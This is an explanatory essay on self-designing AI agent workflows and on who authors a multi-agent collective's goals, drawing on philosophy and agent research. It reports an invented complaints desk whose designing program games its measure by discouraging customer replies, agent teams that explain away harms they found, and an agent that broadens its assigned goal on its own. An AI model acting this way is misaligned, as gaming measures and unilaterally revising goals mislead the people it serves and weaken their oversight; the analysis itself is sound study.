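# Self-designed and self-modifying agent workflows: who sets the goals of an AI collective

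## Agent workflows, orchestrators and collective goals

An agent workflow is the code and written instructions that divide a task among several AI programs and pass work between them. Human designers used to write all of it. Some AI systems now write workflows for other programs or rewrite their own code, and people dispute whether humans still set the goals of the resulting groups or whether that choice has passed in part to the systems.

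A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a task, often with tools such as a search engine or a customer database. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything lasting about an agent is in either the model's trained parameters or the software around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as these two parts together. It calls the surrounding software the scaffold and divides it into prompts (standing written instructions), memory, tools and control logic. All of this is text and code that another program can edit, so the scaffold is a natural place for machine redesign to begin. Editing it is usually faster than retraining the model and easier to undo.

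A multi-agent system consists of several agents working on one task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in such a team by its model, role and tools, the other agents it can reach, and any tasks it starts with. The paper's agents share no chat history, so they can pass on what they find only through messages or files in a common folder.

A workflow determines which agents or model calls run, in what order, and what they pass to one another. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems that follow "predefined code paths", as opposed to agents, which direct their own process. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari et al., 2026) applies it to any executable arrangement of steps, including one that the system works out during the run. The broader usage is better suited to discussing who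 designs a workflow, because "predefined" doesn't specify who defined the paths.

The orchestrator divides the work and directs the agents. It can be a person, a fixed program or another agent. According to *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), orchestration in business software involves interpreting the objectives of the whole system, breaking them into subtasks, coordinating the work and checking the results. An orchestrator that has to interpret an objective partly determines what that objective means in practice.

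### An invented complaints desk

Suppose an online shop receives a few hundred complaints a day, and its customer service manager writes a workflow for three agents. A sorting agent labels each message as a late parcel, a faulty product or a billing error. An answering agent drafts a reply using the message, the label and the order record, and can grant refunds of up to 50 euros. A checking agent compares the draft with the shop's policy, then either sends it or returns it with a comment. If the checking agent returns drafts for the same complaint twice, the workflow passes the complaint to a member of staff.

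This setup is ordinary. Anthropic's guide gives sorting customer-service queries as a standard example of what it calls routing, and describes loops in which one model call writes and another criticises. The manager divided the work when she wrote the program, and the program directs the agents from then on. She could instead have had a fourth agent read each complaint and decide which subtasks it needed.

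What is the goal of this desk? Four different things could go by that name.

The request is what the manager asked for in words: "Settle our customers' complaints fairly and quickly." The measure is the test, score or judgement by which she compares versions of the workflow. She uses the share of complaints after which the customer does not write again within seven days. Each agent also has its own subtask, which is to label, draft or check. The outcome is whatever the three agents together bring about for the shop and its customers.

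A workflow can meet some of these goals and fail others. Suppose the measure rises from 70 to 80 per cent in a month. Some of the extra customers got their refund, but others gave up after getting a courteous reply to a question they had not asked. The labels were right and the replies complied with policy, so every agent did its subtask and the measure improved, but the customers who gave up did not get what they had requested.

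Commercial customer-service software has the same problem. Intercom sells an agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each complaint or query it resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more. That includes a customer who leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. These rules narrow the gap between what is measured and what was requested, but if a customer silently gives up and never returns, the conversation still counts as resolved.

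In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind use the title phrase for behaviour that exploits this kind of gap by satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Another DeepMind scheme, summarised by Analytics India Magazine, separates the designer's wishes, the blueprint used to build the system, and the system's actual behaviour. It has no category for subtasks, and a collective needs one.

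An experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues shows why. They asked a single agent, and a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents running on the same model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to meet the first target would bring the average cost to about $1,445. Every builder therefore had to choose a trade-off, and the teams chose differently from the single agents. With the strongest model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other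 models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. Across the study's other tasks, the gap followed no clear trend.

The transcripts suggest that the division of labour was responsible. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program for harm, and when they did find harm they often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's responsibility. No subtask required the program to miss more sick patients. The most reliable remedy was to change the workflow by adding a written statement of the safety requirements and giving one agent the authority to enforce them across the whole program. The arrangement of the agents can therefore change the outcome substantially even when the request and the model stay the same. Whoever writes the workflow helps determine what the collective does, even if someone else made the request.

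Older agent software came close to letting engineers read an agent's goal directly from the program. Dignum and Dignum (2025) explain in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that the classical "belief–desire–intention" design stores an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments, so an engineer can check its plans against its goals. Agents that run on language models typically keep no such record, and observers have to infer their goals from their behaviour.

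### The collective as an instrument

On the ordinary view, the complaints desk serves the manager's goal and has none of its own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes agents in computer science as "tools or instruments that augment our capacity". The programmer sets the objective, which determines what counts as doing the right thing. American law is similar. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell) reports that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law on acting for others, classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

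The instrument view does not require the instrument to work well. Desai and Riedl accept that nobody can completely specify an objective for a system that operates outside the laboratory. Keeping a self-driving car in the garage would make it safe but useless. They call the gap between the programmer's true preferences and the stated objective the value alignment problem. A defender of the instrument view can treat that gap as a flaw in the tool or its instructions, without concluding that the tool has aims of its own.

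Yet the reasons behind the view seem to assume that a person wrote the program. Powell traces the Restatement's position partly to an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued, among other things, that a programmed machine lacks volition because it only follows its internal programming. That is persuasive when, as for now with the complaints desk, an action can be traced back to an instruction that the manager wrote. If a machine wrote the instruction, the action would depend partly on a choice that no person made. The Restatement itself limits its classification to programs "at present", and Powell argues that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons.

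The dependence may be only apparent. The Restatement refers to the persons who *use* a program, and people often use instruments they did not make. The manager did not write the language model either. As the workflow's author, she worded the request, chose the measure, divided up the work and runs the result. While one person does all of that, nobody has to say which part makes the goal hers, but self-design separates these roles.

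### Three degrees of self-design

*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) divides multi-agent systems into those that human experts design and those that language models design. The second group needs to be divided further to address the question of authorship.

In the simplest arrangement, a separate program designs the workflow and other agents carry it out. The manager might give her code to such a program, which rewrites a prompt or adds an agent, tries the altered desk on a tenth of the incoming complaints, and keeps the change if the measure rises. The outer loop is the procedure around the agents that picks a version to modify, scores the result, and keeps or drops it. The research systems ADAS and AFlow search for workflows in this way. Yue and colleagues also find systems that rely not on a number like the manager's but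 on automatic checks such as software tests, on preferences between outputs, or on written feedback drawn from the record of a run.

A program can also design a workflow without a long search. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, the model can write a script for a user's task, and the script then coordinates other agents, "tens to hundreds" of them according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) contrasts these scripts with the more generic ones that people had written to cover every case, and suggests using the model-written scripts on a support queue, which is close to the invented desk. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference from turn-by-turn direction as "who holds the plan". Here the plan is in the script, whereas otherwise the model would decide at each turn what to start next. The user can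 read the script, edit it or refuse to run it, but the approval prompt appears only in some settings, and in one mode the model decides which tasks warrant a workflow.

A system can also edit its own code. The answering agent at the desk might revise its standing instructions every Friday based on the week's replies. Ren and colleagues distinguish this kind of lasting change from the temporary adjustments any agent makes during a task, such as remembering that the current customer prefers French. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are recent examples, but the idea predates language models. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

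Finally, the agents can arrange their coordination while they work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 agents that had a mission and a communication protocol but no organisation chart. The agents invented specialised roles, declined tasks outside their competence and formed shallow hierarchies, and they outperformed systems with externally designed hierarchies by 14 per cent. The advantage reversed with a weak model, and even the strongest model underperformed with the wrong protocol. This is good evidence that capable agents can organise themselves, but weaker evidence about goals, since the experimenters set the mission.

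The order of these degrees is not a ranking. Agents that reorganise themselves mid-task may depart further from the original design than a self-editing system does, but their changes end with the task, whereas a self-editing system can change one line and affect every later run. The degrees also differ in the records they leave for an overseer. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template of a workflow, the structure used in one run, and the trace of what happened in it. When agents decide their structure during a run, an overseer cannot tell from the template alone which agent did what.

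In the desk example, a designing program is now in charge of improvements. Its best version adds the sentence "If we do not hear from you, we will consider the matter closed" to every reply. Fewer customers write back, the measure rises to 86 per cent, and the outer loop keeps the change. The manager's request and her chosen measure have not changed, but the answering agent now has a further subtask that no person thought of, which is to discourage replies.

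The collective goal is the outcome towards which the agents' joint activity is directed, and it is debatable whether the manager still sets it. She chose the score, and the program found a way to raise it, as she asked. But nobody at the shop chose to discourage complaints, and she might be appalled to learn that her desk does so. Claude Code's automatic permission mode makes a similar distinction for security purposes: a prompt that the script passes to an agent does not count as a request from the user. Goal authorship belongs to whoever makes the choice that determines the collective goal. Rival accounts disagree about whether that choice is the wording of the request, the selection of the measure, the writing of the subtasks, or the decision to keep the desk running.

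## Deciding what counts as writing a goal

The argument that goal authorship passes to a self-designing system is short:

1. The orchestrator of a collective authors its goal by writing the structure that directs the members.
2. In a self-designing system, the system writes that structure.
3. So the system authors the collective's goal.

A version history of the complaints desk would mostly settle premise 2, because it would show which prompts the manager wrote and which lines the designing program added. If the program wrote only part of the structure, then by this argument it is only a partial author of the goal. But people could agree on the whole history and still disagree about the conclusion, because they disagree about whether writing the structure that directs a collective amounts to writing its goal (premise 1).

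In the sepsis experiment, teams and single agents built different programs from the same request. That difference alone doesn't show that organizing agents into a team sets a goal, because many things affect an outcome without setting anyone's goal.

Human work provides a better argument for premise 1. In *Massively Shared Agency*, the legal philosopher Shapiro (2011) describes a man, Abel, who wants his house painted. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do whatever he tells them. Baker scrapes off the old paint and Charlie follows with a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. Baker intends only to scrape. If he intended that the two of them paint the house, he would do something about Charlie's leaving. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two men will have intentionally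 painted the house together. Neither painter supplies that goal, so it has to come from Abel's plan, which combines scraping and painting to produce a painted house.

The agents at the complaints desk resemble Baker. The sorting agent labels messages, and nothing in its prompt concerns customer satisfaction. If the goal of such a collective is in the plan, and a program wrote the plan, the program may seem to have set the goal.

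### Filling in someone else's plan

Abel, however, both intended that the painters paint his house and worked out how they would do it. Shapiro points out that "planning for" other people can mean either, and that a person can do one without the other. A travel agent who draws up a holiday plans for the customer only in the sense of working out what the customer will do. The travel agent may write the whole structure of the trip, down to the hour the driver arrives, but it is still the customer's holiday. Premise 1, as it stands, is therefore false of travel agents.

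The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention explains why. He holds that people's plans are usually partial. A woman who intends to visit Mexico in March may not have chosen a flight yet. Her intention gives her a reason to choose one in time, and it rules out options that conflict with the trip, such as a job that starts on 1 March. It also stays in place unless she finds a good reason to reconsider. Choosing the flight is part of carrying out what she already intends. If she asks a friend to choose it, the friend fills a gap in her plan, and her goal stays the same. In the lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that this capacity for planning, with a few additions, is also enough to explain how small groups act together.

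Shapiro's second version of the painters example is closer to a self-designing workflow. Abel hires the two men without telling them how to do the job. Baker picks up the scraper, so Charlie says he will paint. They have divided the labour themselves, but they didn't decide that Abel's house needed painting. In the extreme case, Shapiro says, the shared plan might be only "We paint the house", with the participants working out everything else. So a program could design an entire workflow from a one-line request, and the person who made the request would still have set the goal.

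Shapiro concedes one point that helps the other side: the main designers of a joint activity must intend that the group carry it out, because otherwise nothing would move them to finish planning it. The designing program is the main designer of the improved complaints desk, so something must take the place of that intention. The outer loop does this by calling for new versions and scoring them. But intending an end is different from choosing it, since Baker could come to care about Abel's house even though the house wasn't his idea. The score drives this design process, so whatever stands in for an intention here is directed at customers staying silent for seven days, and only indirectly at the shop treating them fairly.

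### Settling what a vague end amounts to

The plan-filling defence needs a clear line between ends and means, and another of Shapiro's examples can be used to blur it. Some friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia appoint a captain, partly because they wasted time on their last trip deciding whether to stop in Maine. If she orders the stop, she is filling in the plan if their end is to reach Nova Scotia, but settling part of what their holiday will be if their end is a good holiday together.

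Three philosophers developed this thought into a view called specificationism. Aurel Kolnai argued in the early 1960s, against a common reading of Aristotle, that people deliberate about ends as well as means. David Wiggins took up the idea in the 1970s. He observed that someone who wants an interesting holiday or a satisfying career often has trouble saying what would count as one, and only later has to ask how to get it. On this view, part of choosing an end is specifying it, which means settling what would count as achieving a vague goal.

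In 1990, Henry Richardson set out precise conditions for specifying a norm or end. Everything that satisfies the more specific version must also satisfy the original. The added detail must also be relevant, and must qualify the original by stating such things as what, when, how or for whom. These conditions are stricter than they look, and applying them to the designing program's edits gives results that might surprise both sides of the dispute.

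Suppose the program moves the order lookup ahead of the labelling step, which saves four seconds on each message. This change is plan-filling and doesn't alter anyone's idea of fair treatment.

Now suppose the program rewrites the answering agent's prompt so that customers with the same fault get the same refund, however angrily they write. The manager asked for fair settlements, but she never considered whether fairness meant equal refunds or something else, such as paying more to the parent whose child's birthday present arrived broken. In this version of the desk, equal refunds are what fairness consists in, and they determine who gets the money. Specificationism therefore describes the edit better than Bratman and Shapiro's approach, which would class the new rule as a means to her end, and the program has contributed something to the goal.

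The edit with the sentence "If we do not hear from you, we will consider the matter closed" is different. It fails Richardson's test because it neither specifies the manager's request nor serves it well, since a customer who gives up has not had their complaint settled fairly. The edit is very effective at raising the measure, but the measure fails the same test, because seven days of silence can follow an unfair reply as easily as a fair one. The manager had already replaced her request with something else when she chose to count silences, before the program edited a line. Replacing the goal that someone set with something else in practice, often a means or a measure, is called goal displacement, and both the manager and the program contributed to it.

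Premise 1 therefore needs a weaker form, in which anyone who writes the parts of a structure that determine a goal's content has some authorship of that goal. The argument then gives the program some authorship of the refund rule, but none for reordering the lookup.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a goal is "never completely well-defined" and that any system pursuing one has to interpret it. He borrows the question of whether an imagined AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would still be making paper clips after it had used up all the paper and all the people. Defining the goal in technical language would not remove all such ambiguity, because technical terms depend on other terms and on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Totschnig concludes that a system that learns about the world and reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes,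 determining that goal by itself.

This goes too far. By the same reasoning, a new employee who reads the refund policy becomes an author of the shop's goals. Whether interpreting a request counts as writing a goal depends partly on how much the request leaves open and how much of that the interpretation settles. Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson were also writing about people who deliberate, so their arguments may not apply to an automated search. A search that tries forty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score can settle what "fair" means at the desk without any part of the process considering fairness. Whether that is a choice in the relevant sense depends on what makes someone the author of a goal, and there are at least four accounts of that.

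### Who put the goal there

On the origin account, the author of a goal is whoever put it in the agent. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) provides a hard test of this account. A person who wants to experience the 25th century climbs into a hibernation capsule that will open in 2401. The sleeper can't rely on descendants to protect the capsule, because the children and grandchildren will be dead long before then and later generations may not care. A fixed shelter couldn't move out of the way of a new road, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and calculate whether alliances with other robots would pay off. It forms subsidiary goals, some of which may occupy it for a century. Another robot might persuade it to subordinate its mission to a different one.

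The sleeper seems to be the author of the robot's projects, however long they take, because the robot exists only to keep the sleeper alive. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defends a similar view of actual systems, arguing that any goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve its designers' higher-level goals. One of Popa's examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the information is ambiguous. The workings of the software alone cannot explain that caution, but it makes sense once we know that the designers wanted people to seek help.

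This is the best argument for the origin account, and it also applies to the complaints desk. An engineer could not explain why the desk discourages replies until she learned that the manager had chosen to count them. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most AI agents' goals and that the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. They add that the general idea of agency does not require this, since humans and other animals change their final goals too.

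Dennett uses the robot to challenge people who find the sleeper's claim obvious. He borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to carry genes into the future, much as the sleeper built the robot. If a goal belongs to whatever put it there, human goals belong to our genes. Dennett was writing about intentionality, the capacity of a state of mind to be about something, but the same difficulty arises when deciding who owns a goal. A monk's brain evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce, yet hardly anyone would say that his vow of celibacy belongs to his genes.

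A defender can reply that the sleeper made a choice and genes don't. Dennett acknowledges the difference between a deliberate engineer and an evolutionary process without foresight. Limiting the account to beings that choose protects the sleeper's and the manager's claims, but it helps much less when another robot has recruited the sleeper's robot. The sleeper did build the robot that eventually took up the new mission, but if that is enough, authorship only means coming early in a causal chain. The account also needs a way to decide whether the designing program is a chooser, which it doesn't provide itself.

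### What selection kept it for

On the function account, a device's function depends on what it was selected to do. Dennett gives the example of a coin detector that accepts US quarters in an American drinks machine and is then moved to Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so the detector accepts both. Its mechanism hasn't changed, but if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would recognise quarter-balboas, recognising them is now its function, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, its first response to a quarter-balboa means nothing.

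Dennett takes this from Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 theory defines a thing's "proper function", roughly, as the effect for which selection favoured its ancestors. Her theory also covers things with no ancestors. The function of a chameleon's colouring mechanism is to match whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a patterned cloth unlike anything its ancestors encountered, its new arrangement of pigment still has the function of matching that cloth. This is a derived proper function, which the arrangement gets from the mechanism that produced it.

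The theory suits self-designing workflows unusually well because an outer loop is a selection process. The manager installed the designing program to produce versions that raise her measure, so each new version has a derived function of raising it even before it handles a complaint. After the trial, the closing sentence also has its own selection history, because the loop kept the version that contained it.

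This account is useful because an engineer can investigate it without deciding whether any program has intentions. She can delete the sentence, repeat the trial and see whether the score falls. If the same version also changed "Dear customer" to "Hello", and deleting the new greeting makes no difference, then the greeting merely came along with the sentence. Dennett makes the same point about hearts, which natural selection favoured for circulating blood, not for their rhythm.

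The function account is hardest to apply when two functions fit the history equally well. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed in front of it. The signal from its eye could mean "fly", in which case it was wrong, or "small dark moving thing", in which case it was right. Dennett's answer is that when two interpretations both have good support, no further fact decides between them. The complaints desk had this problem from the start, because its measure counts customers who have given up the same as satisfied ones. Selection for satisfying customers and selection for silencing them would often have kept the same versions. On the function account, there may have been no answer to which of these the desk was for until an edit served one and not the other. The closing sentence was such an edit, and the loop kept it.

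The account is also more useful for identifying a goal than for identifying who wrote it. The manager set up the selection and chose what it rewarded, so she could count as having written a goal that she would be horrified to read.

### Whose reasons the system follows

She might object that a goal she would reverse on sight cannot be hers. The control account addresses that objection. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed its main parts for the debate about autonomous weapons, using "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of a system. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition,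 it must always be possible to trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

These are conditions for control, but they suggest a theory of who authors a goal. The author is the person whose reasons the system follows and who could change the goal. Suppose the manager learns on Monday morning that some of the faulty products are heaters that catch fire, and wants staff to see those complaints at once. If the desk sends them to staff that afternoon, it is following her reasons, no matter who wrote the prompts. The theory is attractive because it makes her the author in this case. It also explains why the travel agent's customer sets the goal of the holiday, since the customer can ask for mountains instead of a beach.

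When the designing program is in charge of improvements, tracing succeeds but tracking fails. The closing sentence can be traced to the manager's measure in a few minutes. She wanted fewer repeat messages because a satisfied customer has no need to write again, but the loop responds to the number of messages and not to that reason, so it keeps a sentence that the reason counts against. An investigator could quickly find the person who looks responsible and still be wrong to think that she controlled what the desk was doing.

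The hardest case for the control account is power that nobody uses. The company that hosts the desk's software could shut it down, but that doesn't make the company an author, since the desk follows none of its reasons. A successor to the manager is a more difficult case. Shapiro notes that a president's orders stay in force under later presidents until someone repeals them. Suppose the manager leaves and her successor inherits forty machine-written edits that he has not read. He can repeal any of them, and the desk will follow his reasons whenever he gives it some. If that is enough for authorship, he authored all forty by accepting the job. If he also has to know about an edit, then no person authors it until someone reads it, and authorship can lapse because the change log is too long to read. Requiring knowledge seems more plausible, despite that consequence. Whether he should answer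 for any damage the edits do before he reads them is a question about what philosophers call responsibility gaps, and it could have a different answer.

### Whether the system can refuse

A system could satisfy every account of authorship so far without being able to reject a goal. On the adoption account, a system can be the author of a goal only if it can take up or reject that goal. Totschnig complains that engineers call a machine autonomous when it only works without human guidance towards a goal that others have fixed. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. In a similar policy argument, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves the highest level of autonomy for AI that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. On the accounts here, those are separate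 conditions, since a closely supervised system might still have adopted its own goal.

The best argument for the adoption account is the contrast between Abel and Baker. Abel could have decided to leave the house as it was. Baker scrapes well, but he doesn't care about the painted house and would scrape a garden shed on the same terms. A program that designs workflows and will maximise any number in its configuration file resembles Baker, however ingenious those workflows are.

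Could a machine resemble Abel? Totschnig's main opponents are writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and abandoning the goal would make achieving it less likely. Totschnig replies that this treats a goal as separate from what the agent understands about the world. An agent with a general understanding would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because of some value or principle the goal serves, and it would ask whether the goal it had been given was valid. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) disputes the idea that an agent which never changes its goal cannot be fully autonomous. Dennis seems right, because a doctor who never wavers from medicine may have made it her own more completely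 than one who changes career. The ability to reject a goal matters for autonomy, and a system could have that ability without using it.

Totschnig presented full autonomy as possible but did not claim that the machines of 2020 had it. He thought their understanding of the world was narrow and stayed fixed while they operated. "Narrow" is no longer a good description, since a language model at the complaints desk can discuss consumer law, the ethics of refunds and the purpose of complaints departments. The model's trained parameters still mostly stay fixed during operation, although lasting changes to its prompts and memory can now make up for this to some extent. None of this establishes that the model judges goals to be valid or invalid as Totschnig imagines, but narrowness is no longer a good reason to rule that out.

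Cases of manipulation pose a problem for adoption. In an example of Alfred Mele's, Ann is a productive philosopher who values her work above almost everything. Beth is equally gifted but has other interests. Their dean, who wants more publications, secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth values just like Ann's. Beth then considers her new values and endorses them. She can reflect on her ends as well as Ann can, yet the dean seems to have done more to set them than she has. Mele argues that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own capacities for controlling her mental life, so the history of a value matters as well as the reflection that follows.

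Training a language model differs somewhat from what the brainwashers did to Beth, because a new model has no earlier values to override. A closer comparison is Derk Pereboom's case of Plum, a man who commits a murder for selfish reasons that he endorses. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing shaped him, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not morally responsible in any of them.

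A trained model looks most like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed from the start. If that history rules out authorship, no amount of reflection would make an AI system the author of its goals, and the origin account is right. If Pereboom is right about the whole series of cases, the same is true of people. A defender of adoption might reply that the dean wanted Beth to have exactly the values she ended up with, while a company that trains a general model has no particular view about a shop's refund rule. That difference is real, but it weakens when a company trains a model specifically to accept the goals its customers give it.

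### The claim that systems already revise their goals

Some writers think that the change has already happened. According to Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, "agentic" systems represent, evaluate and revise their own goals, where earlier AI optimised objectives that came from outside. Haidemariam calls this "synthetic teleology" and expresses its central step as an equation:

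Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δₜ, Eₜ)

Here G is the system's current goal, S is what it has registered about its situation, and Δ is the mismatch it calculates between G and S. E stands for constraints such as safety rules, budgets and company policy. The function f takes all four and produces the next goal. In ordinary optimisation, G would stay fixed and only the actions would change.

Haidemariam's worked example is an agent that reviews academic literature. Its goal is to produce a survey of agentic AI in finance, but it searches the databases and finds very little about finance. It registers a large mismatch and changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI with a subsection on a financial use case. Haidemariam considers this a change to the agent's objective, not just to its actions.

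The agent has replaced the end it was given with a broader one, which goes beyond plan-filling. The change also fails Richardson's test for specification, since a general survey with a section on finance is not a survey of agentic AI in finance. A careful research assistant might make the same change, but would first check with the person who assigned the survey.

Whether the new goal is the agent's own depends on the account of authorship. On the origin account, the claim that it is fails, or at least needs much more support, because a user made the request and designers wrote f and the constraints. Haidemariam rejects designers' intentions as a sufficient basis for purpose, and also departs from accounts based on historical selection, which only partly fit systems whose selection people have engineered. The control account doesn't support the claim either. If the user sees the revised goal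 and can restore the original, the agent has only proposed a change to her.

That leaves adoption, and Haidemariam's definition of an "own objective" does sound like it. A system has one when internal feedback, rather than direct command, governs whether it preserves, revises or abandons its goal. But Haidemariam compares such goals to the setpoints of control theory and explicitly does not require consciousness or desire. A thermostat that lowered its target from 21 to 19 degrees whenever the boiler couldn't keep up would apparently qualify. Systems already revise their own goals under this weak definition, but that tells us little about authorship. The claim would be important under Totschnig's stronger notion, which requires the system to judge whether the end is worth having, but nothing in the literature-review example shows an agent doing that. The example is also an illustration, not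 an experiment. Haidemariam acknowledges that support for the theory is mainly conceptual and that large-scale empirical tests have yet to be done.

The proposed measurements are useful even to someone who rejects the theory. One, goal persistence, is the probability that a goal stays close to its "intended" range after a disturbance, which assumes that someone intended a range. Haidemariam also wants systems to keep auditable logs of every goal revision. With such a log, the person who asked for a survey of finance could find out when the system stopped producing one. Each account of authorship also requires its own evidence.

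| Account | Who authors the goal | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whoever put the goal there | Dated records of who wrote the request, the measure and each prompt |
| Function | Whoever set up the selection that favoured it | Scores of kept and discarded versions, and repeat trials with one edit removed |
| Control | The person whose reasons the system follows and who could change the goal | Trials in which that person gives new reasons, and signs that she has read the edits and can reverse them |
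| Adoption | Whoever can take up or reject the end | Cases in which the system declines or replaces an end, its grounds for doing so, and how training produced them |

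## How AI systems search for workflows, and what people supply

Researchers who build workflow-designing systems usually publish their prompts, code and scores, so a reader can often find out who wrote which part. The two best-known systems, ADAS and AFlow, date from 2024. In both, one language model writes workflows, another (usually cheaper) runs them, and a score ranks the results. Their language models are old now, but later systems follow the same pattern.

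### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, treat the design of agents as an optimisation problem with three parts: a search space of every design the system can express, a search algorithm that explores it, and an evaluation function that scores each design. Earlier systems had mostly searched over the wording of prompts, not the arrangement of agents. Hu and colleagues search over Python code, which can in principle express any arrangement. In their system, Meta Agent Search, a "meta agent" designs other agents.

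The meta agent starts with a human-written framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine work, such as calling a language model and formatting the prompt. It only has to write one function, "forward", which takes in a question and returns an answer. At the complaints desk, this function would take in a customer's message and return a reply, and the sorting, drafting and checking would happen inside it.

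One round of the search goes like this:

1. The meta agent receives the archive, the stored collection of earlier designs with their scores. The researchers seed it with up to seven designs from the literature, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. It proposes a new design, consisting of its reasoning, a name and the code of a forward function.
3. It reviews the proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't novel enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second it goes over the code again with a list of typical errors that the researchers wrote.
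4. The outer loop runs the design on validation questions, a sample set aside for the search, and computes a score. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The design joins the archive with its score, even if the score is poor, and the next round begins.

In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the designs and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. After 30 rounds, the best design for reading comprehension scored 79.4 out of 100 on questions the search had not used, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. In multilingual school mathematics, the best design scored 53.4 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent. The gains on general knowledge (69.6 against 65.9) and graduate-level science (34.6 against 31.6) were small enough that the margins of error overlapped. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those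 questions, which rearranging the calls to it would not fix.

The mathematics designs also performed well on other problem sets. On GSM8K, another set of school problems, the best of them scored 69.5 per cent, 25.9 points more than any hand-designed agent. A full search cost between $300 and $500, mostly for running the candidates.

The winning design for ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, includes a subtask that the meta agent invented. The design writes five candidate programs and collects "human-like" feedback on each. Three model calls then comment on the programs as experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. Another step revises each program three times, and a last one decides on an answer after considering the three best. ARC only checks whether the final grid is exactly right, so nobody had asked for readable code. The meta agent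 added the readability review to get a better score, much as Shapiro's painters divided up the work on Abel's house.

The design's code scrambles the experts' feedback, though. To avoid repetition, it splits all the feedback into single words, removes duplicates using a Python structure that does not keep the words in order, and joins up the rest. The revising step therefore receives a jumble of words instead of the experts' advice. A human programmer would probably call this a bug, but the design solved 13.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 8.0 per cent for the best hand-designed agent, and a search that ranks designs by score does not penalise a bug unless it lowers the score. Hu and colleagues credit the feedback mechanism with refining answers more effectively. Perhaps the jumble still contains useful hints, or perhaps the gain comes from making many attempts and testing them. A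 repeat trial without the experts would help to settle this.

| Part | Who supplied it in Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|
| Task set | The researchers, who sampled questions from public benchmarks |
| Measure | The researchers, who chose accuracy or a similar score |
| Building blocks | The researchers, who wrote the framework and the seed designs |
| Starting prompt | The researchers, who told the meta agent to "maximize the specified performance metrics" |
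| Final workflow | The meta agent, with the measure deciding which design came top |

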